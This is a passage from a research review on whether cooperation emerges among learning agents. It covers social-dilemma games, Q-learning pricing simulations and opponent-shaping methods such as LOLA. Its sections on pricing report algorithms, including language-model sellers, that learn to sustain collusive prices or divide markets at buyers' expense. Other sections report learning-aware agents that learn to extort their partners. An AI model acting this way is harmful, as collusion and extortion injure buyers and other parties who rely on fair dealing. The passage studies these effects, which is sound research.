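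$$\gamma > \frac{c}{b-c}.$$

If $b = 5$ and $c = 1$, steady cooperation yields 4 per round, while a player who defects once gets 5 and then 0 before cooperation resumes. Cooperating is therefore better if $4 + 4\gamma > 5$, or $\gamma > 0.25$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, steady cooperation is worth 8 and a single defection 7. At $\gamma = 0.1$, they are worth 4.44 and 5.04. If the benefit is no more than twice the cost, no discount factor below 1 is high enough to make cooperation better.

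Similar conditions hold when agents receive other kinds of information. The thresholds in the table use a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5. But in the shared environment, the benefit falls to 2 after any defection and returns to 5 once both agents cooperate.

| What an agent observes | Stable cooperative policy | Condition | Threshold for $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last round with the same partner | Win-stay, lose-shift | $\gamma > c/(b-c)$ | 0.25 |
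| A new partner's reputation, with probability $q$ | Cooperate with partners in good standing | $\gamma > c/(bq)$ | 0.22 if $q = 0.9$ |
| Whether the shared environment is rich or degraded | Always cooperate | $\gamma > c/(b_{\text{rich}} - b_{\text{degraded}})$ | 0.33 |

In each row, defecting has later consequences for the defector, which a patient agent takes into account. Patience probably had the opposite effect in Gathering because agents could fire at a rival they saw but had no memory with which to punish an earlier attack. Looking further ahead made attacks more attractive without making retaliation more likely.

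Geng and colleagues also tested whether learners reach cooperation, which its stability alone would not show. They ran simulations in which every entry in the agents' tables initially favoured defection. With a discount factor of 0.999, agents in the repeated game moved to win-stay, lose-shift. This is better evidence for convergence than simulations that start with some reciprocators in the population, although the agents explored at random at first. The agents escaped defection because each update used a limited sample of experience, and chance variation in the samples occasionally made cooperation look better. In a separate stag hunt, smaller samples led to faster escapes.

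Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. Geng and colleagues studied a game in which each member can contribute to a pot that is multiplied and shared equally. The multiplier was 2.8 in a prosperous state and 1.2 in a degraded one. Under their formula, universal cooperation is stable in groups of three or four but not five, because each member's influence on the shared state shrinks as the group grows.

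Poor learning can be mistaken for cooperation. In a one-round game, defection is always better, but two Q-learners that start with high value estimates and rarely explore can still cooperate most of the time. With $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, this can happen only when they explore less than about 29% of the time.

### Neighbours and information

In most of these calculations, an agent either keeps the same partner or learns a new partner's reputation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 deep Q-learners on networks and randomly matched neighbours to play rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, the discount factor was 0.99, and each agent saw its opponent's last action. Agents on sparse networks often avoided mutual defection. On networks that linked pairs at random,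 most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link exceeded 20%, or about six neighbours per agent on average.

Son and colleagues argue that having many neighbours works like a lower discount factor, because the next opponent may follow a different strategy, which makes cooperating now less likely to bring rewards later. They did not vary the discount factor to test this. Their argument also cannot explain their results on networks with a fixed number of links, where defection rose as rewiring shortened the paths between agents. For those results, they suggest that defection spread faster.

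*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) found that cooperation was most common when agents had about three neighbours. It simulated 2,500 Q-learners on a grid, each of which played all its neighbours at once and saw how many had cooperated. With one neighbour, agents almost always defected, and with 12 they kept switching without settling on a policy. An agent with three neighbours has to learn the value of two actions in four situations, while an agent with 12 has to do so in 13 situations, some of which it rarely meets. On networks where a few agents have many links, those hubs hardly cooperated. The opposite has usually happened in models where agents copy successful neighbours.

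Knowing an opponent's identity can also reduce cooperation. Son and colleagues let agents choose their partners and told some of them who each opponent was. When agents knew identities but saw only the opponent's last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions. With five or ten past actions it rose above 50%, and identity no longer had a significant effect. They suggest that knowing identities makes learning easier for defectors than for cooperators. Few agents choose a defector as a partner, so it only has to learn to exploit the one victim it picks, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of its exploiters separately. Millidge lists memory and reputation among the conditions that favour cooperation, and these results support that for knowing an opponent's past actions but not for knowing its identity alone.

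The design of the learning program also affects whether agents cooperate. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026), cooperation among 900 agents sharing a single network collapsed as exploration increased.

### Failures without selfishness

Some failures to cooperate have little to do with conflicting interests. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) built a stag hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two agents that reach the stag together get 25 points each, an agent that reaches it alone loses 1, and a plant is worth 2. Eight versions of the game differed in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and whether the stag moved at random or towards the nearest agent. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common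 method that adjusts a policy directly in small steps. They mostly hunted together in five versions, but in the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they ended up gathering plants instead. Twelve times as much training with better-tuned settings did not help.

Yasir and colleagues then removed the reward for plants for the first half of training and restored it for the second half. The agents learned to hunt, and still hunted often after the plants became valuable again. In one of these three versions, two hunting policies earned about 15 points each and two foraging policies about 2, measured by Leibo and colleagues' method. The agents could therefore reach the better outcome, but whether they did depended on what they had learned earlier.

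The agents hunted successfully when both the stag's starting place and its movement were random, but failed when only its movement was random. This doesn't fit neatly with Yasir and colleagues' view that the complexity of the environment caused the failures. Self-interest is also a doubtful explanation, because a single controller that moved both agents and was rewarded for their combined points fell back on plants in the same three versions, even though it didn't have to rely on a partner.

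Reciprocity is harder to learn when favours are returned much later. *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards, 2025) uses a game based on Manitokan, effigies where people of the Plains Indigenous nations of North America left surplus goods for others. Each quarter of a grid world has its own kind of berry, and agents can leave berries for one another at a central site. At the end of an episode, each agent receives a reward that grows exponentially with the number of kinds it has collected, minus a small penalty for every step. Four agents trained with PPO could have benefited from exchange, but over 7,000 episodes they mostly stayed in their own quarters and hoarded, and the rate at which they dropped berries fell almost to zero.

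The agents may have hoarded because giving did not benefit them, or because they could not connect a gift with a reward that arrived much later. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, separated these explanations with a simpler task. Two agents each have a locked door but share one key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open. An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, but the other agent cannot tell that the key was left as a gift. Every algorithm they tested earned the shared reward less often than agents acting at random. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not solve the problem. Showing them their own last action helped only those trained with a plain policy-gradient method, and even their success varied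 widely, though a correction inspired by learning-aware training reduced the variation. Because agents failed at the key task without any incentive to defect, hoarding in the berry game is weak evidence of selfishness.

### What the experiments held fixed

These results show that agents rewarded for their own points have no general tendency towards cooperation or defection. Their behaviour changes with scarcity, the number of neighbours and what they can observe, often in predictable ways. The experiments provide much less evidence about other reward functions, because no agent's reward in Gathering, Wolfpack or the orchard depended directly on another agent's welfare. Researchers lifted this restriction in the later games Cleanup and Harvest.

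The agents in those three games also could not send messages. Most of the experiments gave them equal abilities, although Perolat and colleagues ran some versions of the orchard with agents that differed in speed, patience, network size or access to the beam. The agents trained with the same partners they would later play. Leibo and colleagues did combine policies from different training runs, but only to measure payoffs, not to test whether agents would still cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They also did not force a trained agent to attack a peaceful one and then let the victim continue learning. That test would help show whether peaceful agents in Gathering had no reason to fire or had never learned to aim.

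## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Two shops that sell similar goods face a prisoner's dilemma. Their combined profit is highest if both charge a high price, but each can win customers by undercutting the other. If both shops let reinforcement learning set their prices and the prices settle at a high level, the learners seem to have cooperated without being instructed to, at their customers' expense. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. It worries regulators because cartel law mostly targets explicit agreements, and these sellers never make one. Economists disagree about how common it would be outside simulations, and about whether the learners are really cooperating.

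### The pricing game

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two sellers whose goods each cost 1 to produce. In each period, both sellers simultaneously choose one of 15 prices. A lower price attracts customers from the rival and some who would otherwise buy nothing. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium price of a one-round game, about 1.47. A monopolist selling both goods would charge about 1.93.

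*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reduces the game to these two prices, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller earns 0.3375 per period if both charge the high price and 0.2229 if both charge the low one. If only one seller undercuts, it earns 0.3679 and its rival earns 0.1180.

Calvano and colleagues' sellers were independent Q-learners that used the same update rule as the forager at the fork, with profit as the reward. Each seller chose from 15 prices, and its "situation" was the pair of prices from the previous period, so its table had 225 situations × 15 prices = 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. In period $t$ a seller picked a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$, so it explored constantly at first and hardly at all by the end. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of the 10,000 combinations of 100 learning rates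 and 100 values of $\beta$. A session ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

They measured the result by comparing the average profit per seller, $\bar\pi$, with the profits under competition, $\pi^N$, and under full collusion, $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

A value of 0 means competition and 1 means full collusion. Across the whole grid of learning and exploration rates, the average was between 0.70 and 0.90. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the average was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. At 0.85, each of the two sellers earns about 0.320 per period, compared with 0.223 under competition.

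### Forcing a seller to cut its price

High prices alone don't prove that sellers have learned to cooperate, because they may just have failed to discover that undercutting pays. Many economists therefore reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that a threat of punishment sustains. Calvano and colleagues looked for such a threat with a forced-deviation test:

1. Train two sellers until their strategies settle, and record their prices.
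2. Override one seller for a single period and make it charge whatever price earns the most in that period.
3. Let both sellers follow their learned strategies again, and record how prices move.
4. Compare the forced seller's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

The forced price cut lowered the profit of the seller that made it in more than 95% of cases, and the loss was about 3–4% of its discounted profit. If the sellers had only failed to learn, the rival would have had no particular response to the cut, and the seller that made it would have come out ahead. Instead, the rival dropped its price from a typical starting point of 1.78 to about 1.54 in the next period, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. After a small forced cut, both sellers cut further, which Calvano and colleagues think would be odd if prices were just drifting back to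 their earlier level.

In the two-price game, two sellers that play win-stay, lose-shift produce the same pattern:

| Period | Seller A | Seller B | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | High | 0.3375 |
| 1 | Low (forced) | High | 0.3679 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 0.2229 |
| 3 | High | High | 0.3375 |

Seller A gains 0.0304 in period 1 and loses 0.1146 in period 2, so the cut is unprofitable at any discount factor above 0.27.

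Two controls support the claim that punishment matters. Sellers with no memory cannot punish, and their profits were only slightly above what the coarse price list alone would produce. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, $\Delta$ fell to 0.16. It rose slightly at still lower discount factors, which they suspect is a side effect of faster updating.

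### Does the test detect punishment?

Den Boer and colleagues found a pair of strategies that passes the test without being an equilibrium. In this pair, sellers A and B both charge the low price only after A alone has cut its price. Forcing A to cut then produces exactly the prices in the table. But A never retaliates against B, so B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.3679 in every period. Forcing B to cut would reveal this flaw. Other strategies might be vulnerable only to a longer series of price changes, and a one-period cut cannot reveal that weakness.

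In another simulation, 1,000 pairs of Q-learners played the two-price game. About 41% of pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift and 2% reached grim trigger, while 53% ended with strategies that were not an equilibrium. Both sellers still charged the high price about 75% of the time, so something other than equilibrium punishment must have sustained many of the high prices.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested the 15-price game more fully. They trained 1,024 pairs, switched off learning and repeated the forced cut. The rival lowered its price in almost every pair, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. When they instead forced a seller to *raise* its price, the rival lowered its own in 960 pairs. This does not rule out punishment, since a strategy could punish any departure from the usual prices. But the return to high prices was weak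 evidence of a deliberate-looking scheme, because in 89% of pairs every one of the 225 price combinations eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle. Those sellers would have returned after any disturbance.

The most damaging result is that, in all but one pair, at least one seller could earn more through a longer deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held each seller's strategy fixed and calculated the most profitable plan for its partner. On average, that plan earned 17.5% more than the partner was actually earning. The average gain was still 10.4% in five pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their sessions reached an equilibrium and that sellers on average gave up only 0.2% of their profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only a single price change followed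 by a return to the old strategy.

If this is right, the sellers did learn responses that make the simplest form of undercutting unprofitable, but they kept prices high partly because they had stopped exploring and so never discovered the better strategies.

### High prices without punishment

Some learners keep prices high even though they cannot punish. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, compared two ways for a seller to update its estimates. In the first, the seller learns only from the price it charged. In the second, it also works out what it would have earned at other prices. When sellers ignored future profits, the first method could lead to near-monopoly prices, while the second led to competitive ones.

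The two-price game shows why. Suppose both sellers have charged the low price for so long that their estimates for it have fallen to 0.2229, just below their estimates for the high price. Both switch, earn 0.3375 and raise their estimates for the high price. A seller that learns only from its own choices now has no reason to switch back, but one that also calculates what the other price would have earned finds that undercutting would have brought in 0.3679, and undercuts. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call the first process, in which both sellers switch and stay, spontaneous coupling. It resembles the process in Bertrand and colleagues' proof, where two players switched to cooperation together because they shared a table, except that here each seller has its own table and the two only happen to change together.

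In this case the apparent cooperation comes from incomplete learning, because it depends on each seller's mistaken estimate of what undercutting would earn. Incomplete learning probably doesn't explain all of Calvano and colleagues' result, since their sellers without memory gained so little.

Coupling also requires both sellers to change price at the same time. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let sellers change prices at random moments and varied how often those moments coincided. When they never coincided, sellers without memory priced competitively. Sellers that saw the rival's current price still colluded strongly, but those that saw only its average price since their own last change hardly colluded. (Asker and colleagues use "asynchronous" for learning only from the chosen price, whereas Conjeaud and colleagues use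 it for changing prices at different times.)

Abada and Lambin raise a further objection, summarised by Conjeaud and colleagues, that "seemingly collusive" prices result from too little exploration. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites later work by Abada and others in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. In Calvano and colleagues' grid, however, profits tended to be highest when sellers explored extensively and learned slowly. The findings may be compatible, because those sellers eventually stopped exploring, and continued exploration makes cooperation harder to sustain. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price game, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium only if sellers pick at random less than 29% of the time.

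### Training time and the choice of algorithm

Even if sellers learn to collude, they may learn too slowly for it to matter. At the midpoint of Calvano and colleagues' grid, a session took 850,000 periods on average, which would be 97 years if sellers changed prices every hour. Den Boer and colleagues add that a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 receives more than 99.9% of its total discounted profit in the first 165 periods, while it is still choosing nearly every price at random. Collusion that emerges later therefore adds almost nothing to the total the seller is designed to maximize.

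They also question why both firms would choose Q-learning, and test it against Exp3, a standard method that favours prices that have earned well and ignores the rival's past prices. The table shows each firm's discounted profit at a discount factor of 0.9999, where 0 is again competition and 1 is full collusion.

| Firm's algorithm | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
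| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The choice of algorithm is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms do better with two Q-learners than with two copies of Exp3, but each does better with Exp3 whichever algorithm its rival uses. All four figures are above zero partly because most prices on the list are above the competitive one. The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that two firms that committed to the same algorithm, settings and starting time would look as if they had an explicit cartel agreement.

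Calvano and colleagues had anticipated the problem of long training times. They pointed out that profits begin to rise long before training ends, and that firms could train their algorithms in simulation first. To test the second idea, they paired trained sellers with new partners. $\Delta$ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, but much of the loss was recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made the same switch with learning turned off, average prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The sellers therefore had to learn to collude again with each new partner, but they did so fairly quickly.

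Newer algorithms weaken the objection about learning time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) used soft actor-critic, a more advanced method than Q-learning, in the same simplified market. In some runs the sellers reached collusive prices much faster than Q-learners, and each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's.

Sellers run by language models need no training in the market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) gives this as one reason the first experiment with such sellers, by Fish and colleagues, matters for policy. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes the result as price fixing. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, firms run by language models divided up markets among themselves, and *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that they did so without communicating directly. Lee and Park tested nine models in *Faithful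 yet Collusive* (2026). The models differed in how much they colluded, and at least one kept prices above the competitive level both in markets with two sellers and in markets with three.

These results make collusion more plausible in practice, but they are weaker evidence about whether cooperation emerges from reward. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about pricing and cartels, so they may be applying what they learned from it. Most experiments also use nearly identical sellers, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out, while real firms would use different models, instructions and information.

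Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Conjeaud and colleagues cite research that found higher profit margins at German petrol stations using algorithmic pricing. But firms rarely disclose how their software works, and the 2025 review finds little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set prices.

### Contingent on the learner, and harmful to buyers

High prices are very repeatable among Q-learners of the original design, appearing at every combination of learning and exploration rates, but they are much less reliable across designs. Sellers with the same reward and the same market can end up near the monopoly price or the competitive one, depending on whether they calculate what other prices would have earned. This pattern resembles Smith and colleagues' result with bacteria. It counts against convergence across learning methods, although luck rarely determines the outcome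 for a given method.

When both sellers in this market charge $p$, the buyers' total benefit per period, after subtracting what they pay, is $0.25\ln(1 + 2e^{(2-p)/0.25})$. This falls from 0.715 at the competitive price to 0.327 at the monopoly price, a loss of 0.388, while the two sellers together gain 0.229. High prices count as cooperation in the sellers' dilemma because they raise the sellers' joint payoff, but they lower the combined payoff of sellers and buyers.

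None of these sellers' rewards depended on anyone else's welfare, so any cooperation between them was instrumental. Adding an intrinsic prosocial drive might not help the buyers. If each seller valued the other's profit as much as its own, both would charge the monopoly price, which maximizes their combined profit, with no need for punishment. If they also gave the buyers' benefit equal weight, the best price would be 1, the cost of production.

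## Agents that take account of each other's learning

The pricing algorithms, like the agents in Gathering and Wolfpack, were independent learners. Other researchers have kept the same game and rewards but changed the learning rule so that an agent also takes account of how its behaviour will affect what its partner learns. Pairs of these learning-aware agents often learn to reciprocate in games where independent learners defect.

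### Looking one step ahead

The best-known rule of this kind is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. A policy here is a list of numbers, $\theta$. A player that remembers one round needs five of them, for its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ is the total reward that agent 1 can expect when the two agents follow these policies. An independent learner changes $\theta^1$ in whatever direction most increases $V^1$, and treats $\theta^2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

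$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2).$$

$\Delta\theta^2$ is the partner's next learning step. It points in the direction that most improves the partner's own reward, and $\eta$ sets its size. The step depends on $\theta^1$, because what the partner learns depends on how agent 1 treats it. If the step is small, the expression is roughly $V^1 + (\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$, and its slope gives the update

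$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\left[\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is agent 1's own step size. An independent learner uses only the first term in the brackets. The second term multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in the partner's policy by how far agent 1 can influence that change.

A simplified repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2. Agent 1 cooperates with probability $x$ after the partner cooperates, and never after the partner defects. The partner cooperates with probability $y$ whatever happens. Agent 1 then cooperates in a fraction $xy$ of rounds, and the average payoffs are

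$$V^1 = 2y - xy, \qquad V^2 = 2xy - y.$$

Suppose $x = 0.4$ and $y = 0.5$. The partner's payoff changes by $2x - 1 = -0.2$ per unit of $y$, so the partner is learning to cooperate less. With $\eta = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.5$, one LOLA update goes as follows:

1. Returning favours is costly, so the independent learner's term is $-y = -0.5$.
2. Agent 1 gains $2 - x = 1.6$ per unit of extra cooperation by the partner.
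3. Each unit of $x$ raises the partner's incentive to cooperate by 2.
4. The shaping term is $0.25 \times 1.6 \times 2 = 0.8$, which makes the sum $0.3$.
5. Agent 1 raises $x$ by $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$, to 0.55.

An independent learner would have cut $x$ to 0.15. Foerster and colleagues leave out a smaller term, which would have raised the sum to 0.35. At $x = 0.55$ the partner's incentive is $+0.1$, so it starts learning to cooperate more. The incentive changes sign at $x = 1/2$, which is Wolfe and Plotkin's ratio of cost to benefit. An agent can gain by reciprocating even towards a defector, provided the defector is still learning.

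In the full game, Foerster and colleagues gave each player −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other player −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the independent learners. When the LOLA agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, they averaged −1.17 per round and played tit-for-tat 66% of the time.

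The choice between these two rules is not a prisoner's dilemma, unlike the choice of algorithm in den Boer and colleagues' pricing game. The table shows a player's average reward per round.

| Player's rule | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A selfish designer would choose LOLA whichever rule the partner used, and if two designers did so, their agents would cooperate almost fully. This result favours convergence, although the comparison covers only two rules. A more elaborate version, which assumes that the partner also uses LOLA, scored −1.17 against LOLA, worse than plain LOLA did.

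### Hidden assumptions and extortion

A LOLA agent needs to know its partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, which a real rival would rarely reveal. Foerster and colleagues replaced the parameters with estimates based on the partner's moves. They tested this in the Coin Game, in which two agents gain a point for any coin they take, but an agent loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents chose their own colour about 80% of the time with full access to the parameters and about 60% of the time with estimates. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour.

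LOLA also assumes that the partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes a game in which both agents push ahead, each expecting the other to give way, and both end up worse off. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) made the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent in *COLA*. Their agents reached nearly the best total payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but did not learn tit-for-tat. Making the assumptions consistent did not remove LOLA's tendency to move away from stable solutions, although earlier work had blamed that tendency on the inconsistency.

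A more serious problem is that influencing a partner can turn into exploiting it. In the simplified game, suppose the partner has learned to cooperate every time and agent 1 always reciprocates, so $x = y = 1$. The same LOLA update is now negative ($-1 + 0.5$), and agent 1 starts reciprocating less often. At $x = 5/7$, agent 1 earns 9/7 per round and the partner earns 3/7. The partner still does best by always cooperating, because its payoff rises with $y$ as long as $x$ is above one half. Press and Dyson described such extortion strategies in 2012.

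### Why independent learners helped others cooperate

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied when extortion gives way to cooperation. Their method does not require access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. An independent learner played 20 episodes of 10 rounds and updated its policy after each episode. The learning-aware agent remembered all 200 rounds and updated only at the end, to increase its total reward. It could therefore learn by trial and error that its behaviour in one episode changed the partner's behaviour in later ones.

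Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents with a mix of partners. Three-quarters were independent learners, and the rest were other learning-aware agents. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. After training, the learning-aware agents extorted the independent learners but cooperated with each other. When the researchers removed the independent learners, the remaining agents defected.

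The simplified game suggests why. Against an independent learner, an agent gains by rewarding cooperation, because the learner then cooperates more. Among fixed defectors, it would not have this reason to reciprocate. Two extorters with $x = 5/7$ do badly together at first, because neither cooperates after a defection. But each reciprocates cooperation often enough to make it worthwhile for the other, since 5/7 is more than one half. Ordinary learning from their games with each other then moves both towards fuller cooperation.

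Meulemans and colleagues checked these steps in a version of the game where they could calculate the gradients exactly. A learning-aware agent that began as a pure defector learned to extort independent learners, with a policy close to Press and Dyson's. When two trained extorters then played only each other, they became cooperative. In a mixed group, even agents that started with a 1% chance of cooperating learned to cooperate, because constant defection was no longer an equilibrium.

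The same analysis explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking a learning step from the partner's current policy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated partner is still much like the real one, which is also trying to shape others, and the agents cooperate. With 20 steps, the simulated partner had become an ordinary independent learner, and both agents tried to extort each other and earned little.

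Cooperation also depended on how the learning rule weighed an action's effect on other agents' learning. The independent learners updated from 16 parallel games, so a single action hardly affected what they learned. Meulemans and colleagues' rule adds up these small effects and balances them against the immediate reward. An earlier rule, M-FOS, gives too much weight to the current episode, and when it was used with the same network and partners, the whole group defected.

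Meulemans and colleagues also tested their rule in CleanUp-lite, in which two agents on a five-by-four grid earn a point per apple. Apples grow more slowly as dirt collects in a river, and cleaning the river earns nothing. Either agent can zap the other, freezing it for five steps. With the same three-to-one mix of partners, the learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly, zapped each other less and earned more than agents trained with the older rules. Learning-aware agents trained only with independent learners got those learners to do more of the cleaning, but the independent learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods.

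### Partners that adapt during a game

Meulemans and colleagues' method still separates fast learners from slow ones. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) combined fast and slow learning in every agent. Each agent was a neural network that took the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma as input. Its weights stayed fixed during a game, but its behaviour could change as the history grew, which is called in-context learning. Reinforcement learning changed the weights between games.

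Weis and colleagues had each agent play half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed players. The fixed players remembered only the previous round, and their five probabilities of cooperating were drawn at random. The agents had to work out from the moves alone what kind of partner they faced. Some agents were trained with A2C, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly. Others used a network trained to predict how games continue, simulating 15 rounds ahead before each move. Under each method, the agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten seeds.

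Weis and colleagues then removed the fixed players, and the agents ended in mutual defection. The agents also defected when the researchers kept the fixed players but told the agents at the start of each game whether their partner was a learner or a fixed player and, if fixed, which policy it had. Some random policies reciprocate by chance, so this second result shows that meeting a few reciprocators is not enough to produce cooperation. It seems to matter that the agents have to find out who their partner is as they play.

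To trace the cause, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed players. It learned to identify each one within a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent's settings and trained a new agent against it. Because the frozen agent adapted to whatever it met, the new one could teach it to cooperate on unfair terms.
3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other within a game, and further training reinforced the change.

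An agent that can adapt to many partners can therefore be extorted by any partner that learns how it adapts. In the mixed group, every agent can extort and be extorted. The last stage was less reliable with A2C. Over five seeds, pairs of extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection.

### Reciprocity without seeing the other's reward

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) build reciprocity into a single agent in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. The agent sees both players' actions but only its own reward. It learns a function $Q_i(s, a_i, a_j)$, the value to itself of its own action $a_i$ and the partner's action $a_j$ in situation $s$. It also learns to predict the partner's response to each of its actions, written $\gamma(a_i)$. To estimate how the partner fares, it swaps the two places in its own value function:

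$$Q_i^C = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) + \alpha\, Q_i(s, \gamma(a_i), a_i).$$

The agent learns a cooperative policy from this sum and a hostile policy from the same expression with a minus sign, which rewards harming the partner. It starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what a cooperative partner would have provided. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to the cooperative one.

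Without the switch, a partner trained with PPO exploited the agent in the prisoner's dilemma, earning 3.7 points while the agent earned 0.7. The switch made cooperation the better choice for the PPO learner. The table shows the players' combined reward, including in the traveller's dilemma, where a player gains by naming a slightly lower number than their partner. The last column gives the results when the switching agent learned at the same time as its partner.

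| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | PPO with a trained switching agent | PPO with a learning switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

Only the PPO learner's cooperation is emergent. It received just its own points, whereas the switching agent's objective includes an estimate of the partner's welfare. In one round of Morri and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, any weight $\alpha$ of at least one-third makes cooperation the better choice. The experiments therefore show that one reliable reciprocator can bring a selfish learner to cooperate, but they do not show how such a reciprocator would arise.

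Morri and colleagues also set the switching rule by hand, and the swap makes sense only if both players have the same actions and similar goals. They aim to avoid needing access to the partner's policy, but their training formula uses the partner's action probabilities. In CleanUp-lite, where the players mainly need to coordinate, the switching agent and a PPO learner earned 16 points together, compared with 18 when the agent always cooperated and 14 for two PPO learners. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs.

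### Whether varied partners favour convergence

Each of these methods needs less information about the partner than LOLA does. Weis and colleagues' agents, which have no model of how others learn and no reward for cooperation, need only a memory of the game and a variety of partners whose identity they do not know in advance. Many real systems could meet those conditions. Weis and colleagues point out that large AI models already learn in context and train on diverse behaviour. On this view, cooperation no longer depends on an unusual learning rule, which strengthens the case for convergence.

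But the experimenters chose the partners, and cooperation disappeared when they chose different ones. Whether cooperation emerges now depends on the population and on what agents know about each other, rather than on the learning rule. The identity result especially weakens the case for convergence, because firms and AI systems often know who they are dealing with. Son and colleagues also found, in a different setting, that knowing identities could reduce cooperation.

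A population that supports cooperation may not last, either. If independent learners do better by switching to a learning-aware rule, as in Foerster and colleagues' table, selfish designers will gradually replace the independent learners that made reciprocity worth learning. Cooperation might survive their loss, since Meulemans and colleagues' extorters learned to cooperate after their independent partners had gone, whereas agents that had never met such partners defected. Two groups with the same rewards and the same current members could therefore behave differently because of whom they had met earlier, which is contingency in Gould's second sense. Weis and colleagues' agents need the random fixed players but not a separate class of independent learners.

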